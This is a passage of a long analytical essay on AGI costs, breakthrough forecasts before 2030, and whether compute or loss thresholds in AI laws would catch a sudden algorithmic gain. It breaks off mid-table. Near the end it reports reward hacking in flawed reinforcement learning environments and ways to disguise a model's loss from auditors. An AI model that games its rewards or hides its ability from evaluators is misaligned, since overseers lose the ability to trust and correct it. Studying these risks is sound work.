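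Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but gives the 10,000-fold figure little weight because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis and better training methods have probably steepened the curve since then. Its more important objection is that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, which is when they were most expensive. A year later, something much cheaper could do the same work.

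In its July 2026 trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR compared AI with people without assuming that a task has a fixed length. The expenditure horizon, METR's term for the budget above which people are more cost-effective than AI, was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

Those figures depend heavily on METR's estimate that each 1% speedup by people costs $2,500, which it based on interviews with two contestants and on an AI judge. With an estimate of $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, and with $10,000 it grows to $14,400. The agents gained only about 1–1.5% in runs of up to $10,000, and METR doubts that cheaper runs would have gained them much more. Both companies have since released stronger models. If an AI's returns stopped falling behind people's, the two curves would never cross, and the AI would be the better buy at any budget.

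### How long an expensive system stays expensive

Suppose an AGI can do a task for $2,000 that an expert does for $800. If its cost falls threefold a year, it becomes the cheaper choice after

ln(2,000 ÷ 800) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.83 years, or about ten months

The threefold annual estimate covers improvements in algorithms alone. If total prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the wait would be five to seven months. The gap was much larger for the o3 puzzles, at $3,000 against $5. Closing that 600-fold gap would take 5.8 years at a threefold annual rate and 2.8 years at a tenfold rate.

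Reliability can matter as much as price. Suppose the $2,000 buys an attempt that works half the time, and checking each attempt costs $100. A success then costs (2,000 + 100) ÷ 0.5, or $4,200. For a success to cost $800, the price of an attempt has to fall to $300, which takes almost 21 months at the threefold rate. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of human checking, so if checking cost more than $400 per attempt, a success would cost more than $800 at that success rate even if the tokens were free.

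### How many copies the training chips could run

A laboratory can run a new model on the chips that trained it. Suppose training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. The chips performed

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A copy that needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token and produces 20 tokens a second uses 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Dividing the total compute available per second by that figure gives about 1.4 million copies.

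This estimate assumes that the chips work as efficiently when they generate text as they did in training. If waiting for memory cut their output to a tenth, they could run only 140,000 copies. The estimate also leaves out the memory each copy needs for its notes and the computing it needs to read them. Each copy produces only one stream of text, so if a job takes a hundred parallel attempts, 140,000 copies could work on only 1,400 such jobs at once. The laboratory would also need some of the chips for experiments, customers and its next training run.

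The total is so large because LLMs take far more computing to train than to run. In this example, training uses as much computing as one copy would use in about 400,000 years. By contrast, Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about twenty times the computing of one year of that engineer's work. If an AGI had the same ratio and took 100 days to train, its training chips could run only 73 copies (20 ÷ 0.274 years). A brain-like system would give its developers a large workforce only if the chips were very cheap, as Byrnes expects them to be.

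### An AGI on one gaming GPU

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090, could run an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann and as fast as a person. His estimate applies about three years after people widely know how to build such a system, by which time they will have made it more efficient than the first version.

He treats the brain as an upper limit on the computing power needed. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If each signal does the work of about one operation, the brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The GPU can perform 8.3 × 10¹³. He expects the system to need much less than the brain's total, because programmers would reproduce what the neurons compute without simulating the neurons. A program that exactly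 reproduced the Super Nintendo needed a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times the speed of the original console, but rougher versions ran the same games on 1990s computers.

Memory is the weaker part of the argument. Byrnes compared the part of the brain that handles language with an LLM and estimated that an adult stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which the GPU could read a hundred times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized thousands of books. The GPU has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and even at full speed it could read 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. He kept his 75% estimate anyway, partly because people probably use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

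Jacob Cannell, who has written about the brain's efficiency, thinks that running a model with as many connections as the brain would take about 100 of these GPUs. He argues that the brain saves computation by spreading its knowledge over a huge number of connections, most of them idle, and that a program storing the same knowledge in 10 gigabytes would need far more computation. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and still seems to do more thinking per operation than the brain. But GPT-3 couldn't do what von Neumann did, so the comparison may leave out whatever makes human thought require so much computation.

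The median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was much higher in 2023. Forecasters expected a human-level AI to need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after its first demonstration. That would take 300 of the chips assumed earlier and cost $900 an hour. Byrnes suspects the forecasters were picturing a scaled-up LLM, and he says they may be right about that kind of AI.

His biggest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with more chips. That seems more likely than not for a first version, since even the transformer's advantages were largely undiscovered at first. But even if the system needed a thousand times more computing power than he estimates, it would not stay unaffordable for long. In 2023 anyone could rent eight powerful GPUs for less than $10 an hour, and a company would pay many times that for a system as capable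 as John von Neumann.

### An AGI for a few large buyers

An AGI built on today's methods could be so expensive that only a few companies and governments could use it. If the system cost $1 million to do a task and an expert charged $800, its cost would take 6.5 years to fall to the expert's price if it dropped threefold each year, or about three years if it dropped tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of the best AI keeps rising faster than prices fall, access to it could become concentrated among organizations with large budgets.

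Such a system would still have buyers. A new drug or a faster algorithm can repay its cost millions of times, whereas an answer to a customer's email is useful only once. Governments might also pay more for an AI than for a person when the work is dangerous or secret. The effect on the economy as a whole might be small, and outsiders would see little sign in wages and employment that AGI existed.

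For an LLM, the most likely of the three cases is a high price that falls within a year or two. In Epoch AI's example, the first AI able to write a certain program charges $50,000 to do it. If prices fell at the fastest recent rate, the same program would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Redwood Research's figures suggest that many tasks would never go through the expensive stage, because models have usually been far cheaper than people even on the hardest tasks the models can do.

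Epoch AI gives two reasons why prices might fall more slowly. A model below a certain size may be unable to act as a general agent, however well its developers distill it. Distilled models also tend to do better on tests than in real work, so the measured fall in prices may exaggerate what customers gain. This second problem matters particularly for AGI, because a distilled model that passed the same tests as the original but failed at unfamiliar jobs would not be general.

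### Why compute could become dearer

All these forecasts assume that the price of chips keeps falling, but a capable AI would increase demand for them. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares the falling cost of inference to James Watt's improvements to the steam engine, which made coal more useful and so increased demand for it. It argues that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold. If a task needs a tenth of the computing but people run twenty times as many tasks, they need twice as many chips.

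An AGI could raise the rent on chips much more. At 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for each copy, the chip assumed earlier could run 25 copies at full efficiency. If each copy did work worth $120 an hour, the chip would bring in $3,000 an hour, and somebody would pay more than $3 an hour to rent it. The rent would not reach $3,000 an hour, because millions of new workers would lower the value of each one's work. But new chip factories take years to build, and until they were ready, buyers would have to outbid each other for chips.

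If better methods in the break-even example still cut the computing for each task threefold a year, but the price of computing doubles each year, the cost per task falls only 1.5-fold a year and the wait to break even grows from ten months to 27. Token prices so far show no clear sign of such a rise in the price of computing. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI limited access to it while adding capacity, but the flagship price had fallen again by November.

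### Why AI research would come first

If chips are scarce, they will go to the most profitable work, which for an AI company is probably its own research. The company gets computing at cost, without the markup that customers pay, and can use a discovery in every later model. If it spends $1 billion on training, a method that makes training 1% more efficient saves about $10 million. The company could spend far more on running an AI than on a human expert's wage to find that method a few months sooner, especially if it had no more experts to hire. Customers already pay for speed on a smaller scale. For example, Anthropic charges double for a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast.

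Using the system for AI research would also reduce its own running cost. If the first AGI doubled the pace at which its developers found efficiencies, the cost would fall ninefold in a year instead of threefold, and the $2,000 task would match the expert's price in five months instead of ten. The laboratory would give up some income, because it could not rent out the chips it used for research. It would also need chips for experiments, which took up most of the budget in METR's trial. An AGI that was too expensive for nearly everyone else could still be worth running at the laboratory from the first day.

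## How likely a breakthrough is before 2030

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI to 2027 or 2028, mainly because AI had begun to speed up AI research. That speedup doesn't require a new kind of algorithm, so a laboratory could reach AGI by 2028 through hundreds of small improvements, without a breakthrough. A breakthrough could also come by 2028 without AGI, if somebody found an algorithm as important as the transformer that year but needed until 2033 to make it work.

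### The wait for another transformer

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the LLM within three years, one of the few forecasts of a breakthrough itself. He bases it on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that after nine years of waiting, the wait will probably last about nine more.

The rule assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between two great advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With nine years gone since the transformer, more than t years remain only if that share is below 9 ÷ (9 + t). So

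chance of waiting more than t further years = 9 ÷ (9 + t)

The chance of waiting more than three years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes sooner. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 50%, and there is still a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance starts the clock. Alexander's list of landmarks includes all three of these:

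| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% |

A forecaster has to know how big an advance AGI needs in order to choose a row, and the formula doesn't provide that. The starting date may also be wrong, because somebody may already have published the transformer's successor. Few people in 2018 could have known how important the transformer was, since most of its advantage appeared only in later, larger training runs.

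The formula also counts years, but it might make more sense to count research. Suppose the amount of AI research doubles every three years. If the first three years after the transformer count as 1 unit, the next two three-year periods had 2 and 4 units, and the coming three years will have 8. The chance of a new advance in those years is then 8 ÷ (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), or 53%.

Harder problems have the opposite effect. If the amount of research stayed the same but each three-year period achieved half as much as the one before, the units would be 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, and the chance would fall to about 7%. If both happened at once, the two effects would cancel out and the chance would again be 25%. Alexander thinks they usually roughly cancel out as a field grows. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will add to that growth, so he expects the next advance to come sooner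 than the formula implies.

Even then, somebody would have to turn the idea into AGI. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. If a new idea led to AGI in only two years, it would have to arrive by the end of 2027 for AGI to come before 2030. The formula gives a 10% chance (1 ÷ 10) of an idea arriving by then. The idea would also have to be sufficient for AGI, unlike the transformer.

### How sudden the last step might be

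A commenter on an AI forum gave about a 10% chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough, made over about a month, will produce very powerful AI when existing systems are still well below that level. The commenter gave about 40%, with a good deal of uncertainty, to a less dramatic possibility, in which very powerful AI arrives while a shift in methods less than a year old is greatly speeding up progress, perhaps only briefly. The commenter did not say when very powerful AI would arrive. The comment probably dates from 2025, since it calls reasoning models the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half.

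A forecast for 2030 requires multiplying these figures by the chance of very powerful AI by then. If that chance is 50%, the month-long breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening before 2030 and the recent shift in methods has a 20% chance. If it is 80%, the figures are 8% and 32%. The 10% figure for the month-long breakthrough is close to the historical pattern in technology, since large jumps accounted for about 14% of progress in AI Impacts' survey.

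The multiplication assumes that early AGI is no more likely to be sudden than late AGI. That is reasonable for someone who thinks LLMs can reach AGI. But someone who thinks they can't should expect AGI before 2030 only if a new method appears and develops very quickly, which means that nearly every way it could arrive that early would be sudden. That person can consistently believe that AGI is unlikely before 2030 and that it would be sudden if it came by then.

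### The forecasts that moved in November

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. One milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in August that their dates had become only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

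The change on November 10 was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. They define this as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it sooner than his colleagues, had previously given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than qualify as AGI.

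The 2027 forecast assumes that companies won't deliberately slow down much, though the forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause.

Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution was

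1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In August, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. The group stresses that such a speedup is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If labor accounts for a third of research output and computing for the rest, as in the earlier example, labor would have to grow about fivefold to raise output 1.7-fold (1.7³ ≈ 4.9).

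The forecasters then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste, meaning its judgment about which experiments are worth doing, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated pointed to late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May. They wrote the update quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

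The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out that METR called its 80% figure a guess and that the public report omits the evidence for ruling out training compute as the cause. nostalgebraist suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration was a delayed gain from reinforcement learning. If AI caused only 20% of the increase, the speedup due to AI was about 1.2×, and the case for a feedback loop is much weaker. But Anthropic's models would still be improving faster than before, so some of the change in dates would still be justified.

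Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. AI's results in mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers changed his mind, because he thinks AI may make similar progress in AI research. He and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's study, so his forecast doesn't independently confirm theirs.

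Pachocki thinks OpenAI could conceivably see many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as AI has recently produced many results in mathematics. Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. Pachocki's forecast is the only November one specifically about algorithms, but he gave no probability, and "conceivably" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

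In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. Measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of within 2027. By November, the group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. So progress had been slower than the scenario on most measures but, if METR is right, faster on research speedup, which matters most for a rapid advance.

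Most other forecasters had made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have given good predictions.

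This record is a good reason not to dismiss early dates just because they sound extreme. But the forecasts covered things like test scores and revenue over a short period. Someone can predict those well and still be wrong about whether AI research will accelerate once AI does all of it.

### Skeptics who think the missing paradigm is far off

LeCun, who was still rejecting LLMs in September 2026, thinks another kind of deep learning may produce the first AGIs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another longtime critic, expects them to come from deep learning combined with something else. Neither opinion implies that AGI is far off, because someone could still find a necessary idea next year.

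A skeptic writing online in 2025 gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years. The skeptic's definition was demanding. It required AGI to learn from as few examples as a person and be just as reliable. The skeptic also cited a finding that about three-quarters of AI experts doubted that scaling up LLMs would lead to AGI, but this doesn't show how long another approach would take.

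The 0.1% figure is hard to reconcile with any reasonable chance of a new paradigm. Under Alexander's formula, an advance as big as the transformer has a 44% chance of coming within seven years (7 ÷ 16). The chance of AGI could then be below 0.1% only if such an advance had less than a 1 in 400 chance of leading to AGI in the time left. The skeptic did think a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to become a working AGI that quickly.

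One reader replied that in 2018 the LLM was little more than a paper or two, and that anyone who had predicted what it could do by 2025 would have sounded absurd. The skeptic answered that those seven years had not produced AGI. Even people who expect LLMs to reach AGI mostly thought it would take another two to seven years, or nine to 14 in all. The skeptic's answer is fair, but a new paradigm would start with far more chips and better software than researchers had in 2018.

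Several pieces of the skeptic's evidence are now out of date:

- The skeptic said that LLMs had never produced a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.
- The skeptic suggested testing LLMs on a video game they had never seen. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though with software to manage its memory.
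- The skeptic quoted Sutskever's view that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. Raschka says OpenAI's loss data show that pretraining has not reached a plateau.
- The skeptic mocked Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's, so he was too early, but by less than the skeptic implied.

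The more basic complaints have held up better. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. That is wrong at least for reliability, since the length of the tasks that the best models complete half the time has grown from minutes to hours. But Astra still fails too often on long tasks to work as an unsupervised employee. LLMs still need far more text than a child hears, and current systems that learn from video are brittle. These gaps are good reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2027, but they don't justify a probability of 0.1% for the years to 2032.

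### Dates, suddenness and what 2027 could show

Some of these forecasts depend on a large new discovery and others don't:

| Forecaster | Event | Date and chance | Needs a large new discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | An advance as big as the LLM | Within three years of May 2026, 25% | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | In 2027, likely | No |
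| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028, 35–65% | No |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030, expected | No |
| Pachocki | Many fundamental advances in pretraining | As soon as 2027, conceivable | No, several advances |
| The skeptic of 2025 | AGI | By 2032, under 0.1% | Yes |

People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how suddenly it will arrive. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how sudden progress would be, and either could have been right whether AGI came in 2030 or 2060. Based on the figures above, the chance of a single month-long breakthrough to AGI before 2030 is perhaps 5–10%. AGI by some route before 2030 is several times as likely, mainly because AI may speed up research that is already going well.

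The first test of the burst should come in 2027, the year in which most of the AI Futures Project's methods place the superhuman researcher. Anthropic's capability score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since, according to 新智元. If it were rising by 50 or 60 points a year by late 2027, with the supply of chips growing no faster than before, AI would probably be accelerating its own development. If it were still rising by about 29, the 2025 acceleration would look more like a one-time change, as nostalgebraist suspects. Lorica plans to track how much of the work on new models is done by AI, a more direct test than any score. If companies still need people in early 2028 to choose their experiments, the November forecast was too early.

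Pretraining loss would help distinguish gradual progress from the other two views. If OpenAI's loss kept falling from about 0.76 at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, it would be about 0.59 at the end of 2027. That would fit a burst, particularly if the gain came from many changes and the time between them was shrinking. Kaplan's curve allows the same check for Anthropic.

If a breakthrough were sudden, by contrast, removing one change and retraining the model would eliminate most of the gain, or a system that had never imitated human text would begin to do intellectual work that LLMs can't. Such a system would be especially strong evidence for Byrnes if it came from a small team with little computing power. An uneventful 2027 would be only weak evidence against him, because he expects almost nothing to be visible until shortly before AGI arrives.

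The most informative test of skepticism about LLMs is how well they do work that no program can grade. If the next models prove more theorems but still can't run a shop well enough to cover its costs, they probably lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply. If an AI can run an unfamiliar business for a year without help, it will be hard to argue that AGI needs a new paradigm.

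## Whether rules on compute or training progress would catch a breakthrough

A laboratory with a much better algorithm can train a more capable model on the same chips, or match existing models using far fewer. The main laws on advanced AI apply to models that took a great deal of computing to train. A laboratory that used fewer chips could therefore have a leading model that those laws don't cover.

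### Why regulators count operations

Regulators want to identify the most capable models early, ideally before training ends. They can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can estimate its training compute from the number of chips a developer has reserved and how long it will use them. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in

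10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

The cost of large runs also keeps the number of regulated companies small. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for such a chip, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $8 million and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $83 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can also designate models below the line |
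| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These laws also count compute used outside pretraining. California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the introductory text of the EU Act includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company that learns it will cross the EU threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, even if training has not finished.

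### A hundredfold gain

Suppose a new method makes training 100 times as efficient. A run of 10²³ FLOP then has an effective compute of

10²³ × 100 = 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer could finish the training run in the same 12 days with 100 chips instead of 10,000, for about $83,000. The model would be as good as one that crosses the EU Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP using the old methods, but training it would take only 1% of that compute. A large laboratory that stopped just short of 10²⁵ FLOP would have a model equivalent to one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP by the old methods, and the Act's presumption still wouldn't apply.

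Lowering the threshold a hundredfold, to 10²³ FLOP, would again catch models as capable as those it was originally meant to catch. But it would also cover many harmless models, such as GPT-3 from 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

Compute thresholds work better when an algorithm's gains depend on scale, as the transformer's did. If the hundredfold gain appears only in the largest runs, a small developer gets much less from it, and a laboratory has to train above the threshold to get the full benefit.

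Ordinary algorithmic progress has the same effect as a breakthrough, but more slowly. European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If efficiency has tripled each year since, a training run of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP can now match one that took 10²⁵ FLOP then.

### Leading models below the American line

Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a figure that includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Those models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them were among the best in the world and no breakthrough is known to have occurred. McCandlish also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, escaped regulation because the rules relied on this threshold alone (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*,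 2026).

California's law probably still applies to Anthropic as a company. A developer that trains even one model above the compute threshold has duties under the law, and McCandlish's claim was about "most" models, so the largest may exceed the threshold. But the safety framework that the law requires has to cover only the developer's frontier models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers the possibility that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks methods introduced since then may have roughly tripled efficiency, in which case a model as good as Fable 5 would now need only about 10²⁶.

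Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it placed no limits on its research. 机器之心 reports that the company would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments and synthetic data, but a threshold that applies to one model at a time would not cover that computing.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. If training efficiency triples each year, a tenfold cut offsets about 2.1 years of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 3), so regulators would need to make another tenfold cut before the end of the decade.

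A breakthrough could be a bigger problem for international agreements. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal to slow AI down, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors can watch every data center big enough to use them. One reader, backslashN, worries that unmonitored clusters may already be big enough, or soon will be. Another reader concludes that secret projects would be easier than the AI Futures Project assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

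### Ability bought after training

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift toward this use of computing would undermine governance based on training thresholds. Given enough computing on each task, a model below the threshold could match a model above it that uses less.

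These amounts of compute are tiny compared with those used in training. If a model uses 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token and writes ten million tokens about one problem, it uses 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ten thousand such problems take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the European threshold, and none of it counts as training anyway.

Ord distinguished this from the computing a laboratory uses to run models during training, for instance to generate solutions from which the next model learns. He thought the effects of using computing during training were harder to predict and could include a form of self-improvement. The laws cover this use somewhat better, since California counts reinforcement learning and the EU's introductory text mentions artificial data.

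*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a similar case. Caputo wrote it when many people suspected that pretraining was "hitting a wall", and he warned that the laws then taking shape relied on pretraining remaining the path to more advanced AI. The sharp improvement in pretraining in 2026 weakened that part of his case, but reasoning still adds to what pretraining achieves. Redwood Research found that models usually do even their hardest tasks for a small fraction of the human cost, which suggests that this loophole has mattered less so far than Ord feared. It would matter more for a government or company willing to pay $3,000 a puzzle.

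A regulator could also limit the computing power used to run a model. In *Compute accounting technical details*, Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running. He wants to prevent AGI until developers can guarantee its safety. His running cap is generous enough to let 2.5 million copies work together as a single system, at the 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second assumed earlier for one copy.

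### Filters, revisions and other triggers

Defenders of thresholds see compute as an easy first filter, not a measure of danger. Regulators use it to pick out a few models, which they then examine using tests and expert judgment. The EU AI Act works roughly this way. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose the risks the law is meant to address, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of business users.

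This responds well to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but it is less useful for catching a breakthrough, because the Commission has to learn that a small model is unusually capable before designating it. A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research has no business users, so counting them would not identify it.

Regulators can also revise the threshold. The EU Act lets the Commission change it as algorithms improve, and California's Department of Technology has to advise the legislature each year on whether the state's definitions need updating. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the caps for the same reason. Revision can keep up with steady progress, which regulators can measure and even anticipate, for instance with a law that divides the threshold by three each year. But they would always be late in responding to a sudden hundredfold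 gain, and if the laboratory kept its method secret, they wouldn't know that the threshold needed changing.

Some proposals use capability as the trigger. Aguirre counts a system as AGI if it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and its developer would need government approval of a safety plan before training it, however little compute it took. That would cover the hundredfold case in principle, but the developer would have to predict the system's capabilities before training, which is hardest with a new kind of algorithm. Aguirre would also make developers of advanced AI strictly liable for harm, even if they had been careful, but he would exempt models that stay well below the compute caps, which would include the low-compute AGI that Byrnes expects.

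Company size is easier to establish than capability. California's law already uses revenue, but only in addition to compute, so the revenue condition narrows the law's reach. Revenue is also a poor guide to who might find a new algorithm. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A trigger based on research spending would cover such a company, and it would cover a large laboratory however small its individual training runs became. Like any trigger that depends on money, it would miss a group of fifteen people with a few gaming GPUs.

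### A common limit on loss

Pachocki's proposal avoids part of the problem by measuring what training achieves. If a new method let an LLM predict text equally well with a hundredth of the training compute, its loss would be the same, so the limit would apply as before.

He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone. His example of such a milestone, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is a successor to the present practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Each later limit would have its own milestone.

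Pachocki didn't specify the first limit, but he expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased November model already had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the pace that Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in

(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years, or about two and a half months

Companies would have to agree on a measurement very soon, and their current ones don't match. On Anthropic's own test, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in 2023. If regulators applied a limit of 0.70 to each company's published figures, they would have to ban every model Anthropic has made. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to correct, and they are probably right, since a neutral body could measure every model's loss per character on the same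 text.

Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss "a natural metric to track". Mowshowitz, who quotes her comment, also thinks loss is useful but says it leaves out at least half of what matters.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees with OpenAI that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. On December 4 he gave three reasons against basing a limit on loss.

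His first objection is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would miss a breakthrough there. By his figures for OpenAI's models, for example, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

He also argues that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. 机器之心 lists several ways, such as changing how training winds down, adding other training objectives, or testing the model on text formatted differently from what it has learned. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't choose models for their low loss. Lowering a finished model's test scores, by contrast, would require a company to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

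Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A very capable model could do without the letter Z, but if it gave every Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once. A subtler version might be enough, though. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million to a type of token that makes up 1% of the text. That adds up to

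0.01 × ln 1,000,000 ≈ 0.14

to its average loss, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to its model at 0.76. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would appear to be at 0.83. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch such tricks by inspecting the training program and data, and by training the model a little further to see whether hidden ability reappears. They are less sure what to do about honest changes of method. If a company stopped training its models to predict the next token, it might be unclear whether it was cheating.

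Kaplan's last objection, about safety, is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put a smaller base model through much heavier reinforcement learning, and might even slip ordinary text prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic graders), and a flawed one can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

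He supports this with audit scores for four Claude models that went through the later stages of training in the same period. A lower score means less misaligned behavior:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
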